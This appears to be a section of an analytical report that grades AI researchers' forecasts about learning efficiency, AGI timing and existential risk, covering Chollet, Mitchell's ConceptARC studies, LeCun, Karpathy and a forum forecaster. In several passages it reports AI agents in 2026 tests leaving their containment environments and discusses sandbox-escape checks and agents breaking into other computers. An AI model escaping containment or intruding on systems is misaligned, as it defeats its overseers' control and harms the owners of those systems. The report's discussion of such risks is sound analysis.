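Chollet made his best-known statement on the long-term danger of AI before ARC, in a November 2017 essay called *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He was replying to an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind.

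Chollet's argument against this goes roughly as follows.

1. Intelligence depends on its setting. A mind works well with a particular body in a particular environment, and Chollet doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats any other when you average over all possible problems.
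2. More brainpower does not bring a matching increase in achievement. Millions of people have very high IQs, and few of them do anything extraordinary, because their circumstances limit them.
3. Most of what humans can do depends on things outside the brain, such as language, books, tools and institutions.
4. No single person has ever designed a mind greater than their own. If anyone does so, it will be civilization as a whole, working over generations.
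5. We already know systems that improve themselves, and they do not explode. Science uses its own discoveries to make more discoveries, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Yet Chollet judges that science progresses at a roughly constant pace, because new discoveries get harder and large groups are difficult to coordinate. Whenever one part of the system speeds up, another part holds it back.

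He concludes that a machine able to improve AI would add to a process already under way, without making it run out of control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a long reply the following month. He argued that the theorem is irrelevant because the real world is a very special case, not a random sample of all possible problems. He also argued that something about the brain itself must matter a great deal, because chimpanzees have brains not so different from ours, yet no upbringing or environment would let them build a civilization.

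I think Yudkowsky is right about both points, and the evidence about IQ is weak for a similar reason. Differences between people are small compared with the difference between a person and a chimpanzee, and we can learn little from them about a machine outside the human range.

The argument about bottlenecks is much better. If half the time needed to build a better AI is spent thinking and half waiting for experiments to run, a machine that thought infinitely fast would only double the speed. If thinking took nine-tenths of the time, the process would become ten times as fast. The speedup therefore depends on how much of the work can't be hurried, which neither Chollet nor his critics could measure in 2017.

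A simple equation helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Call a system's ability I, and suppose it improves at the rate

dI/dt = c × Iᵏ

where c is a constant and k says how much being more able helps with becoming more able still. If k is 0, ability grows by the same amount every year, which is Chollet's picture of science. If k is 1, it grows exponentially. If k is greater than 1, it becomes infinite within a finite time on paper, which in practice means that it shoots up until something else stops it. Good's scenario needs k to be at least 1 for a long while. Chollet in effect claims that it is close to 0 once we count the whole system and all its bottlenecks.

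The essay's main claim is *not testable* so far, since nobody has built a machine that designs its own successors without people.

### What his definition adds

Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as learning efficiency gives him another reason to doubt that intelligence could grow without limit. Even a perfect learner needs some information, so learning efficiency has a ceiling. Suppose a game could follow any of 1,024 rules, and each experiment gives a yes or a no. No player can be sure of finding the rule in fewer than ten experiments, because nine can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

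This is true, but less reassuring than it may seem, because the ceiling could be well above human level. Astra already needs about half as many moves as the typical person who finishes a level. The definition also leaves out speed, the number of copies and stored knowledge. A million copies of a system that learned as efficiently as a person, working day and night, would count as human-level under the definition but could be far more powerful than any group of people. Someone worried about catastrophe cares about that power, whether or not it is called intelligence.

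### From manipulation to extinction, 2018 to 2024

In his 2018 essay *What Worries Me About AI*, Chollet wrote that the real danger was that companies and governments would use AI to manipulate people. A social network that controls what its users read and measures how they react can learn to steer what they believe. He raised the same worry in a 2019 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, where he also defended his argument against an intelligence explosion.

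He did not extend this concern to extinction. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Chollet objected on Twitter that no existing AI technique could pose such a risk, even if scaled up much further. This fits his view at the time that language models could only repeat what they had stored, in which case a bigger one would be no more dangerous in a new situation.

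In 2024, Chollet told the physicist Sean Carroll that intelligence is a tool for reaching goals and has no goals of its own, and he applied this to AGI as well. He said a dangerous system would also need autonomy and aims, which people would have to build in.

I find this less reassuring than the essay suggests. Companies build autonomy and goals into their systems because many customers want to buy systems that can carry out long tasks alone. A system can also do harm while pursuing an innocent goal that somebody gave it. In 2026, agents in several companies' tests left the environments meant to contain them without needing any deep purpose of their own.

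### What moved after o3 and after Astra

After o3, Chollet warned that such systems would soon compete with human work, but he does not seem to have said that o3 made him more worried about a catastrophe. The model did undermine one of the reasons he had given in 2023 for considering language models safe, which was that they only repeat what they have stored. That reason no longer holds if a model can adapt to tasks it has never seen.

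ARC Prize entered the policy debate in the months after o3, publishing recommendations for the US government's AI Action Plan on 12 March 2025 and a statement on the plan on 29 July, six days after the White House released it. The founders clearly wanted a say in American AI policy, but this does not show that they had become more or less afraid of AI.

The clearest sign that Chollet and Knoop had changed their views came with Astra, when ARC Prize wrote in September 2026 that it was exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, the subject of Chollet's essay. Both men reviewed the post before publication. The foundation therefore considers self-improvement worth measuring, which it had no need to do for the models of 2024.

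Knoop's emphasis on invention suggests the same conclusion. A system can't deeply redesign itself without new ideas, so a benchmark for invention would test an ability that an intelligence explosion requires. But neither Chollet nor Knoop seems to have presented such a benchmark as a safety test.

The same post contains the closest thing to a response to that year's incidents. In the runs where Astra could write its own code, it worked inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. According to a footnote, nobody saw any evidence of it trying to break out.

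ARC Prize was right to report this, but the finding is weak evidence of safety. Astra could solve the games with the tools it had, so it had little reason to leave. ARC Prize also doesn't explain how it looked for attempts. And we can't infer much from a few games about how the same model would behave in a hacking test, where breaking into systems is part of the task.

### Is it consistent to change the dates and keep the view of risk?

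Chollet has moved his AGI date by several years, but he doesn't seem to have published a comparable revision of his 2017 argument or his later statements on extinction. He posts often and gives many talks, so he may have said more about the risk, but he has publicized any change in his view of it much less than his new dates.

These views can be read as consistent. The essay is about what happens after a machine reaches human level, and the dates are about when that will be. Someone can believe that AGI will arrive in 2030 and that the same bottlenecks that limit human progress will then limit its progress. The ARC results don't contradict this, because solving puzzles and games quickly doesn't show that a system can speed up experiments or build chip factories. The plan to measure self-improvement also fits, since Chollet accepted in 2017 that science and technology improve themselves and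 denied only that this process would become explosive.

Critics can answer that Chollet's AGI date and his view of the risk are connected. AI has twice improved faster than he expected, first with o3 and then with Astra, so he should be less sure that progress can't become much faster. An earlier date also leaves less time to prepare, which matters even if no intelligence explosion follows. Many of the dangers people now discuss, such as agents that break into other computers, don't require an explosion, so even a good argument against one doesn't address them.

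I think those who read Chollet's views as consistent are right about the logic, and he doesn't have to drop his 2017 essay because of a game benchmark. But the critics have the stronger practical argument. If AGI may be only a few years away, that essay and a few remarks about goals are weak grounds for confidence that it will be safe.

Chollet could improve on this by saying in advance what would change his mind, as he did for language models in June 2024. A benchmark for self-improvement would be a good opportunity to do so. For example, if each version of a system improved the next one by a larger amount, with the same computing power and no extra help from people, that would be strong evidence against the bottlenecks he described. If the improvements kept shrinking, that would support his view.

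## Mitchell, LeCun, Karpathy and others who argued from learning efficiency

Many of Chollet's forecasts included a number or a deadline, which makes them easy to grade. Most other researchers who say that AI learns inefficiently have given neither. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has tested her doubts with experiments without predicting dates. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has made sweeping claims about what language models can never do. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving research, has given a rough year for AGI.

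### Mitchell's puzzles about concepts

Three days after OpenAI announced o3, Mitchell wrote in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) that she had liked ARC because solving it was supposed to require hardly any training on such puzzles, only a few demonstrations of each one, and little computation. The best contest entries of 2024 instead trained on large numbers of extra puzzles, created extra demonstrations, and generated many candidate answers. She was surprised that this worked so well, and a bit disappointed.

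Mitchell had raised a different problem with ARC the year before. If a program solves one puzzle about counting, it may have used a trick that works only for that puzzle. To test for this, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell chose 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", and wrote ten puzzles for each in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). Sameness was another of the concepts. In one of its puzzles, the solver has to keep only the objects with the same shape. In another, the solver keeps lines that run in the same direction, and in a third, compares two halves of the grid. Each puzzle has three test grids, which makes 480 tests.

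They made the puzzles easy for people and recruited participants online. After excluding 67 who failed the simplest puzzles or gave nonsensical explanations, they had 415 left. People and machines got three guesses at each test.

| Solver | Tests solved |
|---|---|
| People | 91% |
| Winner of the 2020 ARC contest | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 25% |
| GPT-4 with fuller instructions and a worked example | 33% |

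People scored at least 83 per cent on every concept. In the first test, GPT-4 scored 33 per cent on its best concept and 3 per cent on its worst, extracting objects from a grid. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) wanted to be sure that a poor prompt had not caused the low score. The last row gives their result, from *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*. They also tested GPT-4V, a version that could see images, on the 48 simplest tests. It solved about a quarter of them, while the text version solved about two-thirds and people 95 per cent. The researchers concluded that a large gap in basic abstract reasoning remained between people and the best AI.

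Moskvichev and colleagues also came close to stating a condition for crediting a system with understanding when they introduced the 2023 benchmark. They wrote that good performance across many variations of a concept would be "strong evidence that the system has understood the concept in a generalizable way."

### What happened when o3 caught up

A model met that condition in 2025. Mitchell's group gave the same tests to three reasoning models. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3 solved 77.1 per cent at its medium setting, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 66.0 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 60.2 per cent. People solved 73.0 per cent, down from the earlier 91 per cent, because this time only the first guess counted.

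Measured by correct answers, the gap had closed in about two years, so the group's 2023 claim *held and was later overtaken*.

But the researchers had also asked each model to state the rule it had found. They sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the demonstrations in some unintended way, and those that were wrong. When o3 and Gemini were allowed to run Python code, their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule about 27 per cent of the time. The figure was about 19 per cent for Claude and about 7 per cent for people.

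The human figure is less certain than the others because the team couldn't classify about 19 per cent of the rules people gave with correct answers. If we leave those out, it rises to about 9 per cent (7 ÷ 81). People would do as badly as o3 only if nearly all the unclear rules were shortcuts too, which seems unlikely.

A stated rule also might not describe how a model found its answer. The team checked, and the rule matched the grid in over 90 per cent of the cases they examined. When they ran the models three times on 48 of the tests, the overall rates, including how often the models took shortcuts, were fairly stable. But a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only a little over half of the tests.

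### Why the reason for a correct answer matters

One of the group's puzzles shows a strip of coloured cells, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude received the colours as numbers, as models do in nearly all ARC tests. Its rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. The rule fitted the demonstrations and happened to give the right answer.

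Some invented strips show how that can happen:

| Strip | Colour in the middle | Second-smallest number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 4 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 5 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 2 5 | 2 | 5 |

If the first two strips are the demonstrations, both rules fit them, but they give different answers on the third strip. When a strip has three different colours in random order, the wrong rule still gives the right answer a third of the time, so a benchmark with one test grid would often count it as a success.

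Correct answers reached with the wrong rule are a serious problem if intelligence is learning efficiency. Someone who learns "take the middle one" from two strips can use it on every later strip, and perhaps on a row of books. A solver with the wrong rule needs more examples before it can do the same. The two look equally efficient if we count only demonstrations and correct answers, though one has learned much more from the same evidence. ARC scores can therefore make a model's learning look more efficient than it is.

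The numbers may be part of the cause. They are arbitrary labels for colours, and people who see the grids as pictures have no reason to put red and blue in numerical order. Beger and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they saw numbers.

The team also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the public ARC puzzles with each digit replaced by a symbol, such as "&" for 2. Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79 to 65 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23 to 15 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. They infer that the model had become too used to the standard format through training on ARC. This is plausible, and it fits ARC Prize's own suspicion that models had learned ARC's colour code. But strings of punctuation may also be harder for a model to process, which could explain some of the drop. GPT-5.2 also still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a format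 it had probably never been trained on.

When the puzzles are shown as images instead of text, a sceptic who quotes only the scores makes the opposite mistake and underrates the model. Even with Python tools, o3 produced the right grid for only 29.2 per cent of the tests, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent, so it often understood a puzzle but failed to draw the answer.

Mitchell's group did change its standard to some extent after a model passed. In 2023, the group considered doing well across the variations strong evidence of understanding, and in 2025 it no longer did. But it supported the stricter standard with new evidence. Mitchell had also asked in December 2024, before the study, whether o3 was solving ARC puzzles by the kind of abstraction they were meant to test, and had suggested checking by trying variations on each puzzle.

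### Ten test grids for every puzzle

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), including Beger and Yi, did this on a larger scale in a follow-up study, *ConceptARC at Scale*. They built a program that generates new puzzles for the 16 concepts and released 1,600 of them. Each puzzle has ten test grids, which makes it very hard to pass with a rule that only sometimes works.

They tested models that anyone can download, not the leading commercial ones. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5 per cent of the test grids. But each puzzle had ten test grids, and every model got all ten right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

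This result may be weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because even a careful person would sometimes make mistakes. Someone who got each grid right 90 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all ten right on only about 35 per cent of the puzzles. Without human results on the same puzzles, we can't say how much of the models' inconsistency comes from wrong rules and how much from mistakes in applying the right ones.

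The same study contains evidence against the idea that models only find shortcuts. Mondorf and colleagues found that puzzles with the same kind of operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar activity inside the networks even when their rules were quite different. This activity corresponded more to operations than to concepts like "inside and outside". The models had formed stable abstractions, though not the ones the puzzle designers intended.

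The generator also tests a small prediction from 2023. Moskvichev and colleagues did not believe that anyone could automatically produce interesting, diverse variations on a concept without a system that understood the concept. The generator has no such understanding and only combines ready-made layouts, actions and ways of selecting objects, yet an independent reader could name the intended concept for about 97 per cent of its puzzles. The prediction failed, unless one thinks the new puzzles are too uniform to count. However, people wrote the ready-made parts and had to correct about 6 per cent of the puzzles by hand.

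No comparable study of rules includes GPT-6 Astra. This objection probably applies less to its success on ARC-AGI-3, because a player has to act on a theory of the game through at least six levels, and a theory that fits only by luck will usually fail on one of them.

### Mitchell on new situations and on risk

Mitchell has not tied her doubts to an AGI date. She said at a scientific meeting that the core of understanding is being reliable and "doing the right thing in a new situation" (Science News, *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*). In early 2025, she and Martha Lewis concluded that GPT models were still significantly weaker than people at generalizing across variations of a problem (University of Amsterdam, 2025). They had tested GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the finding is about base models.

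In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, she wrote that AI systems perform extremely well until they unexpectedly don't, and that they struggle with tasks that differ enough from their training data. At the time, the best published score on ARC-AGI-3 was under 2 per cent. Less than three months later, Astra learned the same kind of game in fewer moves than people. Her claim *held and was later overtaken* for unfamiliar games. Her broader point, that skill at one task is a poor guide to a model's skill at similar tasks, has held up better. Astra, for example, got worse at some kinds of work while it improved at others.

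Mitchell's view of the risk seems to have changed little. In Toronto on 22 June 2023, she and LeCun argued against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, which Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio defended (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). In the 2026 essay, she traces the fear of an AI that goes "rogue" to the metaphor of AI as an individual mind. She says some scholars prefer to compare AI to writing, markets or libraries, which would lead people to regulate it like other technologies. She thinks it is urgent to understand the systems' "most pressing dangers", but she doesn't say that extinction is one of them.

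But calling an AI agent a library or a mind can't settle the question, because neither metaphor changes whether the agent breaks into another company's computers.

### LeCun's teenage driver

LeCun often asks why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, when self-driving cars need vastly more and still can't drive everywhere. His argument from learning efficiency compares the teenager's driving practice with all of the machine's training. Before those 20 hours, a 16-year-old has already been awake for more than 70,000 hours and has spent much of that time watching things move, stop and collide.

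LeCun would agree, and this is his main point. He thinks people learn quickly because they have already learned how the physical world behaves, mostly by watching it, and that machines need to do the same. So he is arguing more that text is the wrong data than that people need little data.

LeCun was still comparing machines with people in 2026. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports a talk he gave seven months after leaving Meta to co-found the company AMI Labs. He said that machines can't yet do what a ten-year-old can, and that we have no household robots and no "level five" cars, meaning cars that can drive themselves anywhere a person could. These statements were true, though driverless taxis carry passengers within set areas of several cities.

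He added that language models are "completely useless, essentially" with real signals, such as video from industrial sensors. That is an overstatement if he meant images in general. When Mitchell's group presented its puzzles to o3 as pictures, the model did badly but still found the intended rule in two-fifths of them.

### Pushing the table

LeCun made his most testable claim to the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, he said, the object moves too. He believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down, so a language model would never learn it, even one as powerful as an imaginary "GPT-5000".

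GPT-4 could answer questions of this kind in 2023, and so could models that had learned only from text. The claim, which covered even a hypothetical GPT-5000, failed within about a year.

LeCun claimed that text doesn't contain information about how tables behave. It evidently contains enough for a model to work this out, perhaps from thousands of stories in which somebody bumps into a table and spills the coffee. Mitchell, who shares many of his doubts, accepts in her 2026 essay that language captures an enormous amount of information about the physical world. A model that answers the question correctly might still control a robot arm very badly, so it may be fair to say in LeCun's defense that writing a correct sentence about a table isn't the same as knowing how tables behave. But his claim was about what information text contains.

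Later in 2022, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in the magazine Noema, in a passage Mitchell quotes, that a system trained only on language would never come close to human intelligence, even if it were trained until "the heat death of the universe." This claim is *not testable* in practice because hardly anyone is still trying to reach human intelligence with language alone. The leading companies now also train their models on images and reward them for solving problems.

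### A path that others may be leaving too

LeCun repeated his general view throughout 2026. He said at Davos in January that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, and he told an audience in April that "AI sucks" (Fortune, 2026; Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In September, the month Astra came out, the French magazine Alliancy reported that he called language models "not a viable path".

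LeCun doesn't deny that language models are useful. In an interview in Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, he said there was clearly a market for them. He objects that systems which predict words don't understand the world. In a debate with the DeepMind researcher Adam Brown, which The Decoder covered, he said the fundamental problem was how the models make predictions. These arguments would apply even if language models learned from very little data, so this report doesn't grade them as part of the efficiency view.

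LeCun's statement that language models are not a viable path is *not testable* yet and may remain so. If a system containing a language model reaches human-level intelligence, he can say that the other parts made the difference. Chollet's forecast about "an LLM" had the same problem with o3, but it at least specified a score and a deadline.

We also can't infer much about the date of AGI from his view of the route to it. Fortune reports that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind agreed with him at Davos that today's language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, and called them "nowhere near" AGI. Yet by that autumn Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years.

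LeCun has been consistent about risk. In the 2023 debate he said that people would keep AI under control, according to the forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. In October 2025, *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, an opinion piece in The New York Times, said he found talk of existential risk ridiculous. He told Shaastra, in *The future of AI is not LLMs*, that having smart machines would be like having a staff of very clever people, and that we shouldn't feel threatened by them. This reassurance is about machines smarter than we are, so it depends on our ability to control them, not on language models being a dead end. His comparison with a human staff assumes that such machines would be as easy to manage as people.

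### Karpathy's decade

In October 2025, Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away, which means around 2035. Two of his reasons concern learning efficiency.

First, language models don't keep learning. If you explain something to a new colleague on Monday, they will usually remember it on Tuesday, but a model begins each conversation with the same weights. Companies can give it notes to read, which helps, but the model hasn't learned the job the way a person would.

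Second, reinforcement learning uses little of the information in each attempt. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens on a maths problem and gets the right answer. In the simplest form of this training, every token in the attempt becomes more likely, including those in mistaken steps that the model later abandoned. The model receives at most one bit of information, right or wrong, for the whole attempt. A person would review the solution and notice which steps had helped.

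Karpathy also argued from reliability. He had learned at Tesla that going from 90 to 99 per cent takes about as much work as going from 99 to 99.9, and he expected the same for AI agents. This argument has little to do with learning efficiency, but it is probably a large part of why he predicted ten years rather than five.

His estimate is *not testable* until about 2035, and he doesn't seem to have given a new one since Astra. The model's results bear on his first reason, though. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning and summaries of older material, so good notes can largely substitute for memory within one game. But a job lasts for years, and no ARC benchmark tests whether notes would be enough for that.

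Karpathy thought that AI would continue a long process of automation rather than cause a sudden break, which is close to what Chollet argued in 2017. He worried about a gradual loss of control, in which people understand less and less of what their systems are doing. That could happen without an especially efficient learner.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is an even clearer example of someone who holds the efficiency view and still worries about AI. In the autumn of 2025 he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", as Mitchell quotes him, and called the problem fundamental. But he saw it as a research problem that somebody would solve, and he expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. Meanwhile he was running Safe Superintelligence, a company whose purpose is to make such a system safe.

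### Less than one in a thousand by 2032

Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, have drawn much stronger conclusions from learning efficiency. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* distinguishes generalizing from doing many things, giving the example of DeepMind's MuZero, which could play 57 Atari games but not a 58th. Another post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025), stresses how far the model fell short of typical people.

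Both examples are now outdated. A model passed 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 about 15 months after that post, and Astra could learn a 58th game, at least if the game was as simple as those in ARC-AGI-3.

In October 2025, one contributor made the boldest forecast in these discussions, putting the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1 per cent. The contributor argued that AGI has to learn from as little data as people do, because new situations come up all the time and nobody can train a system for each of them in advance. Current models need far more data than people, and the contributor added that making them bigger won't fix that and that the supply of text may run out around 2028. The contributor also pointed to self-driving cars, which still can't replace drivers everywhere after many years and a great deal of money, and concluded that harder jobs must be further off.

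The best objection was that AI can do human work without learning as efficiently as people do. A system that is a hundred times faster than a person and a thousand times cheaper can try many more approaches. The critic also pointed to Waymo's driverless taxis, which do real work without being AGI. The forecaster answered that the taxis operate only in chosen areas and that people help them remotely.

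The objection makes the forecast less important but not less likely to come true, since the forecaster had included human data efficiency in the definition of AGI. If AI could do most jobs by 2032 while learning inefficiently, few people would find it comforting that AGI, by that definition, had not arrived.

They also argued about mathematics. The forecaster said models were only searching the literature for human mathematicians, but would count it as a new idea if a model read the literature and came up with new proofs. The critic expected this within two years. By mid-2026 models were helping people solve long-standing problems, so the forecaster's condition was at least partly met well before the two years were up.

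The number is hard to defend. The forecaster claimed to be a little over 95 per cent confident in it, which leaves a nearly 5 per cent chance of being wrong about how AI works. If the chance of AGI by 2032 is only 10 per cent in that case, this alone adds about 0.5 per cent (5% × 10%), five times the stated limit. Chollet, who started from much the same view of intelligence, expected AGI in about 2030. The efficiency view doesn't lead to any particular date without many further assumptions.

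The forecast is *not testable* until 2032, unless AGI comes sooner.

### What 475 researchers doubted

The forecaster also said that about three-quarters of experts don't think larger language models will lead to AGI. The figure comes from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI.

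Those 361 or so responses show that Chollet, LeCun and Mitchell were not on the fringe of their field, but not that most researchers hold the efficiency view, because someone can doubt scaling for many other reasons, such as its cost. The question also didn't cover when AGI would come, so a respondent who expected one new idea and AGI by 2030 could have given the same answer as one who expected neither this century.

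The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. In March 2025 it could have meant larger base models, which had already stalled on ARC, or reasoning models, which were only six months old and improving quickly. The respondents' opinion is therefore not testable, and anyone who says that later progress refuted or confirmed it has to decide first which kind of model the respondents meant.

### Who changed their mind

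| Who | Main claim | Verdict by October 2026 | AGI date | View of existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | 2023: people are far ahead of AI in basic abstraction | held, overtaken in 2025 on correct answers | none | sceptical, little change |
| LeCun | 2022: no language model will learn that objects move with a table | failed | none tied to this claim | dismissive, no change |
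| LeCun | 2026: language models are not a viable path | not testable | none tied to this claim | as above |
| Karpathy | 2025: AGI is about a decade away | not testable | about 2035, no known change | worried about a gradual loss of control |
| Sutskever | 2025: models generalize far worse than people | not testable as an AGI forecast | about 2030 to 2045 | serious, founded a company on it |
| Forum forecaster | 2025: AGI by 2032 has a chance below 0.1% | not testable | after 2032 | not part of the forecast |

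Nobody in the table seems to have moved an AGI date because of a test result, as Chollet did twice. A simpler explanation than stubbornness is that their predictions were less specific. Chollet had said how well language models would do on a particular test and by when, so he and everyone else noticed when he was wrong, as on 20 December 2024. A single test result can't do the same for someone who says only that language models are not the way to human-level intelligence.

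Mitchell is a partial exception. She gave no dates, but her group reported that o3 had overtaken people on the group's own benchmark, and then investigated why. Her doubts are now more precise than in 2023, and anyone can check them by giving a newer model the same puzzles and reading the rules it states for solving them.

LeCun could do something similar without changing his opinion, because he has already named two things machines can't do, driving anywhere and doing housework. He would only need to say whether a robot that runs on a language model would count.
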